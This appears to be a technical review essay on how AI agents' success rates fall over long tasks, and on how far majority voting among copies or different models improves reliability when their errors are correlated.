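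If the agent recovers from errors at a steady rate, success still falls exponentially, though ten times more slowly in this example. It falls more slowly than exponentially only if the agent gets better at repairs as it goes, or catches earlier mistakes in a final review. Human results may show a similar pattern. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the data may mix people of different ability.

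The curve also flattens if only a few steps decide the outcome. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticise the common argument that language models must fail on long outputs because every token carries the same risk of error. They divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge, and the rest, which the surrounding words largely determine:

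$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for the two kinds. For an agent, these could be decisive and routine steps. If a hundred-step task had ten decisive steps with a 5% error rate each and 90 routine steps with a 0.01% error rate each, the agent would succeed 59% of the time. On a thousand-step task with only 20 decisive steps, it would still succeed 32% of the time. If the errors in the hundred-step task were instead spread evenly over its steps, the agent would succeed about 60% of the time, but with the same error rate per step it would complete fewer than 1% of thousand-step tasks. A test at a single length cannot distinguish these cases.

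How quickly the curve flattens depends on how the number of decisive steps grows. If that number grows with the square root of the task's length, and routine errors are negligible, success follows a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.5$, close to the 0.6 that Ord cites for agents. If it stops growing, longer tasks are no less reliable than shorter ones. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates together on one benchmark, and their evidence is about tokens rather than agents' steps. An agent's decisive steps might well grow in proportion to the length of its task, since reconciling twice as many refunds probably means twice as many difficult cases.

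Errors can also make further errors more likely. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, a mistake would not have become more likely than not until turn 69.

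To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model reads. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models tested without step-by-step reasoning. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

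Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of how developers train such models, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Self-conditioning may be weaker in the many current agents that use reasoning models, but Sinha and colleagues also report it on more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

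Self-conditioning starts only after the agent's first mistake, so it cannot lower the chance of a run with no mistakes. It does harm on tasks where the agent could have repaired the first mistake but makes several more before it notices.

### Telling the causes apart in logs

An overall success rate cannot distinguish these causes, but a log that records whether each step was right often can:

| Cause | Pattern in the log |
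|---|---|
| Mix of easy and hard tasks | The error rate differs between tasks but stays level within each |
| Recovery | The agent corrects errors at later steps and the run succeeds |
| Decisive steps | The errors that ruin runs cluster at a few kinds of step |
| Long text | The error rate rises with position, even in runs with no earlier error |
| Self-conditioning | At the same point in the same task, errors are more common after an earlier error |

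The comparisons have to be within tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 5% in the other half, and no error affects any other. When the tasks are pooled, the error rate is 4.3% right after an error and 3.0% after a correct step, because errors are more common in the hard tasks. This could wrongly suggest that errors cause more errors. If runs instead stop at their first error, the pooled error rate falls from 3% at the first step to 1.1% at the hundredth. The agent could then seem to improve as it goes, when the rate falls only because few runs of hard tasks last that long.

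Even within one task, an early error may reflect something else about the run, such as a slow tool or an unusual reading of the instructions. Inserting errors deliberately, as Sinha and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Zhao recommends combining this with repeated runs of the same task, cut off at several lengths. The retailer could have its agent reconcile the first 10, 50 and 200 refunds of one month, several times each, and repeat some runs with a wrong entry planted early in the record. The retailer would need a correct answer for every entry, which is realistic for bookkeeping. This is much harder for work such as writing software, where a step may look wrong until a later one makes sense of it.

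## Running several copies and taking a vote

The simplest vote is triple modular redundancy with three copies of an agent, in which the majority answer wins. If each copy fails with probability $q$ and the failures are independent, exactly two copies fail with probability $3q^2(1-q)$, because any of the three could be the one that succeeds. All three fail with probability $q^3$. The vote goes wrong in both cases, so its failure rate is

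$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

For a larger odd number $n$, the vote fails if more than half of the copies do:

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

| Failure rate of one copy | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting helps most when each copy is already reliable. A vote among three copies cuts a 1% failure rate by a factor of 34, but a 30% failure rate by less than a third.

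The formula somewhat overstates how often a wrong answer wins, because two failed copies outvote the third only if they give the same wrong answer. If each copy fails 10% of the time, and a failed copy is equally likely to give any of five wrong answers, the 2.8% consists of 0.6% of tasks where a wrong answer wins and 2.2% where all three answers differ. The retailer could hand the tasks with three different answers to a human.

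A vote among three copies doesn't always require three runs. If the first two copies agree, the third can't change the result, so the software needs to run it only when they differ. With a 10% failure rate, the first two differ on about 18% of tasks, so the average is about 2.2 runs per task. *EMS* (2026) applies this idea to larger groups by calling agents one after another until the majority is settled.

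### When a vote makes things worse

If a copy fails more often than it succeeds, voting raises the failure rate, as the last row of the table shows. Condorcet published the general rule in 1785, in a work on jury and assembly decisions. If voters are independent and each has a better than even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The majority becomes almost certain to be wrong if each voter's chance is worse than even.

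The condition applies to each task separately. A vote of three raises agent B from 80% to 90% because its failures are random, but leaves agent A at 80% because its failures are systematic. An agent with a good average may still fail 60% of the time on a few tasks, and voting makes it worse on those.

Condorcet's jurors chose between two options. When there are more, the right answer only has to be the most common one to win. If an agent is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over six alternatives, each alternative gets 10%, and a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer. If its wrong answers are all the same, that answer gets 60% and will almost always win a large vote. Condorcet also assumed that votes are independent. Ladha later extended the theorem to correlated votes, as Anchan and Sen note in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026).

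Von Neumann added the possibility that the voter itself makes mistakes. Suppose that a voting gate gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever its inputs, and that each of its three inputs is wrong with probability $\eta$. Its output is then wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

In a long computation, the outputs of one layer of gates become the inputs of the next. If the gates err 1% of the time, the share of wrong signals settles at about 1.03%, however many layers there are. If they err 10% of the time, it settles at 14.6%. Once the gates' error rate $\varepsilon$ reaches one sixth, there is no stable level below 50%, and after enough layers the signal carries no information. The parts therefore have to be right more than half the time and the voter more than five sixths of the time. Even then, the result is never more reliable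 than the last voter.

### MAKER: a vote on every step

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, similarly restores the signal after every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution in one go usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

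MAKER starts a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. Because no prompt includes the earlier history, confused reasoning in one call cannot affect later steps.

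For each move, the software collects answers until one of them has $k$ more votes than any other. To see how well this works, consider the worst case, in which the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer has all the rest. Every sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the two answers swap places. The winning sequence contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

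$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With a 1% error rate and a required lead of $k = 3$, the vote is wrong about once in 970,000 steps and needs 3.06 answers per step on average. A fixed vote of five copies would be wrong about once in 100,000 steps and would use more answers. Waiting for a lead is more efficient because the software requests extra answers only for steps where the first ones disagree.

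A task of $s$ steps succeeds if every vote does. Setting $(P_{\text{step}})^s$ equal to the target success rate $t$ and solving for $k$ gives the lead that the task requires, rounded up to a whole number:

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s} - 1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

For a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without an error:

| Error rate per step | Lead required | Answers per step, on average | Answers in total |
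|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |

At a 0.2% error rate, increasing the lead from two to three raises the chance of a clean run from 1.5% to 99.2%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would need a lead of four at the same error rate.

Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by estimating error rates on a random sample of steps for which they already knew the right moves. Among the commercial models they tried, gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole task. It needed a lead of three votes, and with that setting MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

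Few steps remained undecided after three rounds of voting, and their number then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. One step took 18 rounds. Its published samples show two wrong answers that moved the same disk, apparently because the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. The two answers gave different positions after the move, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for wrong answers.

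### The discard rule

MAKER discards an answer before the vote if it is longer than 750 tokens or does not follow the required format. Software often tries to repair badly formatted answers, but Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. The format check also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. In one long answer, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of another and found three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached that round's limit of 2,048 tokens.

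About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate. The main benefit was that fewer steps had two wrong answers in their first two votes. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, one or two such steps would be expected in the whole puzzle. Without the discard rule there were many more, which matters because a vote can fail at a step that the model often gets wrong.

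### Why each agent gets only one step

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each agent made several moves before the vote. An agent that makes $m$ moves gets all of them right with probability $p^m$. The wrong answers contain errors in different places, so they rarely match one another, and most of the votes are wasted. The cost of the whole task is then approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}$$

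where $c$ is the cost of one answer for a single step. At a 1% error rate, giving each agent ten steps raises the cost of the 20-disk puzzle by only 9%. With 100 steps the cost doubles, and with 1,000 it rises about 17,000-fold, because only one answer in 23,000 is right throughout.

The formula assumes that an answer for ten steps costs ten times as much as an answer for one. This makes small steps look better than they are, because both calls read the same instructions. The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same when an agent works through more steps at once, which makes small steps look worse than they are. If a single step is awkward to define and error rates are around 1%, an operator could probably give each agent several steps without losing much.

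### How far the result extends

In this experiment the researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, the software could compare answers character by character, and each prompt contained everything the model needed for the next move. Few office tasks meet all these conditions. Cognizant's own summary of the research, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names creative reasoning as the next step.

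A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose it to test how models cope with more and more steps, not to find a solution. Another objection is that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors. They answer that some safety-critical systems do not, and that ruling out every error exposes problems researchers would otherwise overlook. Both replies are fair defences of the experiment, but they do not show that the method works on tasks that nobody could write a program to solve.

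The paper describes one full run, and one success in one attempt only rules out success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. The pattern of a million votes is better evidence because it closely matched the theory.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents multiply two large numbers and define the steps themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split the problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this for each part until the parts were small enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The experiment covered only arithmetic, where every problem has one right answer.

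Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the vote on Checkers Jumping, a less regular puzzle in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to change places by sliding and jumping. With $n$ checkers on each side, this takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and waited until one move led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers a side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 a side (168 moves).

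On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes those steps less reliable. By MAKER's formula, a step with a 60% error rate comes out right in 40% of single answers but in only 23% of votes that require a lead of three. The length of a task matters less than whether it contains such a step. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping every time with 14 checkers a side, but only 20% of the time with 13.

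Pushkin and Abbé address this by looking ahead when the first answers for a step disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the software votes on what these predictions imply for the current step. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 checkers from 16% to 56%, and the rate with 13 checkers reached 76%. The method used four to five times as many tokens as the plain vote.

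They tested the vote without MAKER's discard rule and say it is unclear how much the rule would help. In the worst cases they show, o4-mini dropped a checker from a long row of one colour and GPT-5.2 added one, so the boards had the wrong number of checkers. A format check that counts the checkers would reject these boards before the vote, just as MAKER's check rejects a position with a missing disk. Their results are therefore good evidence that voting alone fails on hard steps, but weaker evidence that the full MAKER method would fail too.

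Anchan and Sen tested short assignments on a task much like the retailer's bank reconciliation, in which a model works through a ledger one transaction at a time. A summary passed from one agent to the next can lose information. They call this loss the handoff tax. A single agent avoids it but has to work with a text that keeps getting longer. They measured the two effects separately and used the results to predict that handing over every five transactions would work better than using a single agent once a ledger had more than about ten. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. This supports dividing work into small parts, but it is not a test of voting.

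### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for business tasks. Their system, from the AI company Lyzr, divides work such as checking invoices into small actions and gives each action to five copies, which can run on different models. If the copies disagree too much, it adds more, up to 13. Patel and colleagues report reaching the Six Sigma target of 3.4 errors per million actions with models that each fail 5% of the time.

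That figure appears to be a calculation. According to the paper's appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", the formula given above for independent copies. The paper lists three kinds of task but does not give the number of actions tested. By the rule of three, demonstrating the figure directly would take about 880,000 consecutive actions without an error, each with at least five copies.

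The calculation also contains mistakes. With 13 copies that each fail 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4. And the system does not use 13 copies for every action. The published algorithm accepts an answer once 60% of the copies agree, so three matching wrong answers out of five would pass without any extra copies. By the paper's formula, that could happen up to 1,160 times per million actions. In the paper's examples, the system adds copies after a vote of three to two or even four to one, but the published algorithm does not do this.

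Independence matters even more. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. They also give a formula for correlated copies, in which the system's error rate can be as high as

$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,q$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate for independent copies. With $\rho = 0.08$ and $q = 0.05$, this gives 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Solving the formula correctly for 13 copies gives about 0.00005.

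The few results that look like measurements also fit the calculation badly. Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of actions had contested votes, such as three to two. If the copies failed independently 5% of the time, votes that close would occur in about 2% of actions. Some tasks may have been ambiguous, as the researchers suggest for customer-support tickets. They also acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the copies share. The design may well be useful, but the paper gives no good reason to expect 3.4 errors per million from it.

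### Answers that do not match word for word

A vote needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, and mistakes in that rule can cancel out the benefit of voting. Suppose that each of three copies is right 90% of the time, but words the right answer in one of two equally common ways that the software treats as different. On 12% of tasks, no answer then gets two votes, which is more than the 10% on which a single copy would fail. A rule that is too loose counts wrong answers as votes for the right one.

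The safest solution is to vote only on the parts of the output that must agree. For the retailer, these are whether to pay the customer, how much and to which account. A program can compare those three fields exactly, and one copy can then write the letter. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines both kinds of agreement. With ten agents, of which up to two may be faulty, it first requires at least five to give the same verdict, then compares their explanations. If the explanations differ too much, it can still accept the verdict alone, as long as no other verdict has as many votes. A lead of one vote worked in practice, but the paper proves that a guarantee would need a lead of more than two.

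When the text itself matters, software can group answers by meaning. The Six Sigma Agent converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings are similar enough. This takes little compute and correctly groups "$5M" with "$5,000,000". But "the customer is entitled to a refund" and "the customer is not entitled to a refund" may also have similar embeddings, because they share almost all their words.

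A language model can do the grouping instead. In *D-Mem* (2026), a model judges whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing, and must then copy one of them word for word so that it can't write a new answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) has a model sort any number of answers into groups and return one from the largest. With both methods, the vote can return the wrong answer if the model groups the answers incorrectly.

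Agents can vote on answers that do not match by choosing from a list. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), each agent writes a solution, the software numbers the solutions, and each agent replies with the number of the one it thinks is best. This works for essays or plans, where three good answers may have little in common. Condorcet's condition then applies to the agents' skill at judging answers. A well-written wrong answer can win, and the vote cannot help if every solution on the list is wrong.

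For code, comparing what programs do makes more sense than comparing how they are written. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on the same generated inputs and grouped those that produced the same outputs. Under this method, two correct repairs count as votes for the same answer even if they differ on every line. Programs in one group may still behave differently on untested inputs, so the test inputs need to include unusual cases.

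The copies need to vote before any action is carried out, since three copies that each send a refund would pay the customer three times. The software can collect each copy's proposed next tool call, compare the tools and inputs while ignoring trivial differences such as spacing, and run the winning call once. This can fail when several next steps are equally good. For example, one copy may look up the order first and another the policy, and both may reach the right decision. Alternatively, each copy can finish the task in its own test version of the database, and the software can compare the final states and apply the winning changes to the real one. This works only if the software can provide a test version of everything the agent touches, which is difficult for emails and payments.

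Voting on whole runs also gives up MAKER's advantage of correcting each step before the next begins. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that a vote of three improved the accuracy of multi-step agents by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on single-answer reasoning problems. The paper attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to trust an answer. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models tested, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. A retailer using this rule would have to send around four in ten requests to its staff.

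## Whether the copies fail together

Copies of an agent rarely fail independently, although the binomial formula for a vote assumes they do. They tend to fail on the same tasks, often with the same wrong answer.

### How correlation limits a vote

Suppose $N$ copies attempt the same task, and each result counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one result and $r$ the correlation between two copies' results. The share of right answers then has variance

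$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

The first term in the numerator comes from each copy's own variation, and the second from pairs of copies that vary together. Independent copies would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so the correlated copies are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent votes. This is the formula by which repeated runs of a few tasks lose information in a test. At $r = 0.3$, eight votes count as only 2.6, as Nitarach (2026) calculates in *Model Capability Dominates*. The effective number can never exceed $1/r$. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1, which are worth about ten.

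Measured correlations are often higher than that. On the easier GAIA questions, $r$ for GPT-5 was between 0.74 and 0.77, so no number of its runs would count as more than 1.4 votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 answers counted as 1.65 votes. Yet the deviations of one model's answers from its own average on each question were almost uncorrelated. The answers varied randomly, but around an average that was itself wrong, and the other models tended to be wrong in the same direction.

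A larger vote gives a steadier result, but on some tasks the steady result is wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds in 98% of runs on nine tasks out of ten, and in 30% of runs on the tenth. For simplicity, suppose also that all wrong answers to a task match:

| Copies in the vote | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 30% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 21.6% | 92.1% |
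| 5 | 99.99% | 16.3% | 91.6% |
| 9 | Almost 100% | 9.9% | 91.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

A vote of three copies does slightly better than a single copy, and a vote of nine does slightly worse. The vote of three fails 7.9% of the time, but it would fail only 2.2% of the time if the agent's 8.8% failure rate were the same on every task. The hard tasks don't meet Condorcet's condition, so a large enough vote always gets them wrong. *Odds Law* proves that if every task met the condition, correlation would only make the vote converge more slowly.

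*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how many failures remain under a particular assumption about difficulty. Each copy gets a score on each task, drawn from a bell curve, and fails if the score is too low. A share $\rho$ of the score's variance comes from the task and affects every copy equally, and the rest is the copy's own luck. If one copy fails with probability $q$, an unlimited vote fails with probability

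$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For copies that each fail 10% of the time:

| Share of variance that copies have in common | Failure rate of an unlimited vote |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% |

Under this assumption, a vote among unlimited copies always beats a single copy that is right more than half the time overall. The vote does not beat the single copy in the earlier example, because the failures are concentrated on tasks where the agent is usually wrong. An operator therefore cannot tell from a correlation alone whether voting will help.

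Correlation also weakens stricter voting rules. The retailer might pay a refund only if all three copies approve it, because a wrong payment costs more than a needless refusal. If each copy failed independently on 8.8% of tasks, all three would be wrong on 0.07%. In the example, they are all wrong on 3.4%, about 50 times as often. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and uses it to choose how many votes to require. It finds that correlation can change which threshold costs least.

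### The same mistake in separate programs

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would avoid this problem, because different people would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

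Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But as many as eight failed on the same input. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with 127 expected if they had failed independently. The students had worked separately, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

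Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models across five agent systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115.

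Most of these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is huge, but a circle whose diameter joins the two farthest points contains all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

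The count of 429 understates how closely the failures were linked, because it counts an input the same way whether two programs failed on it or many did. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs:

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
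| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

They conclude that using several agent-written programs is a useful engineering strategy even though their failures are correlated. The vote cut average failures by two thirds, and it protects an operator who might otherwise have picked the worst program.

The same figures also support a less favourable reading, in which voting worked as the theory predicts on separate mistakes but poorly on the shared one. The shared mistake accounts for an average of 157 failures per single program and 131 per vote of three, a reduction of only a sixth. The other 230 failures per single program came almost entirely from mistakes that few programs made, especially those of the worst program, and voting removed nearly all of them. Larger votes would slowly have reduced failures from the shared mistake too, because 30 of the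 48 programs did not make it. Programs that did make it would still have formed a majority in 27% of groups of five, but not in a vote of all 48.

Twenty-seven individual programs never failed, so an operator who could identify one of them would not need a vote. More testing would probably have identified one, since a program with the shared mistake has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. Such testing requires a reference program or another source of right answers, which the researchers had but most operators do not. Without one, an operator can still learn from cases where the programs disagree. Ron and colleagues propose future research on using correlated faults to detect and refine ambiguous specifications automatically.

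The experiment covers one specification and one program from each combination of model, agent system and language, so its exact numbers would probably change if the agents wrote the programs again. But studies of both human and AI programmers have now found that separately written programs share mistakes.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

Agents built on different companies' models, perhaps the nearest equivalent of independent programmers, may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options,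 the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by a few percentage points. Accurate models also agreed more than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had disclosed any connection, so models sold under different brand names may still be the same model.

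Some of the agreement among accurate models could come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong and counted as agreeing. Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors distort tests in which one model judges another. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

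On programming problems, by contrast, strong models shared fewer failures with other models than weak ones did. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest on about 30 others. In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed together on ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size that a problem allows, the share was 72%.

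This may be consistent with Kim and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. Pato Nogueira and colleagues asked how often two programs fail on the same test, given how often each one fails. Kim and colleagues asked whether two models' answers matched when both were wrong. Two strong models might fail together only rarely, yet still give the same wrong answer when they do. Both measures matter for a vote, because joint failures go unnoticed only when the wrong answers match.

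Models that fail on different tests may still share a fault. Pato Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and not on how the values were arranged.

Such overlap can leave a vote among newer models less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate that figure.

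In Manrique and colleagues' study, the 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the majority vote beat 11 of them. An operator who could not test the models would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random, so the paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. But a vote of 15 independent models of this accuracy would have reached about 98%, so shared errors removed most of the possible gain.

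The paper also notes that on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the group knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because each question had four options, and 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

In other cases, the minority's right answer does come with better reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare the copies' arguments at the points where they diverged. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some copy was right, this method chose the right answer 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote. The experiments used only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

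### What each kind of variety buys

Pato Nogueira and colleagues compared votes among programs that had something in common with votes among programs that differed in it. For each group, they calculated how much reliability a vote would have gained if the programs had failed independently, and what share of that gain it actually achieved. For votes of five:

| What the programs share or vary | Share of possible gain when it is the same | When it differs |
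|---|---|---|
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 24% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, but the benefit depended heavily on which ones. The best pair achieved 69% of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse with five votes than a single program did on average. No combination beat the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, was 97% reliable, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS by itself. These absolute figures are uncertain, because the paper reports that single programs were 88% reliable on average, but its counts imply that only about 68% of the programs it kept passed every test. The comparisons between groups are probably more trustworthy.

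If several models come from the same family, they can outvote the others without adding much information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* could not distinguish the correlation within model families from the correlation between them, but *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, changes the voting rule to address the problem. It takes a vote within each family, then a vote among the families. By its analysis, this helps when families differ in size, errors correlate more within families than between them, and each family is usually right. If a large family is the only reliable one, reducing it to a single vote would make the result less accurate.

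Varying the prompt is the easiest way to make attempts differ, but it seems to achieve little. In a mathematics competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, Nitarach took a weighted vote of eight attempts by one model. When all eight attempts used the same ordinary prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With three different mixtures of four prompts, which gave instructions such as starting with small cases or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. A smaller model with the ordinary prompt averaged 31.0.

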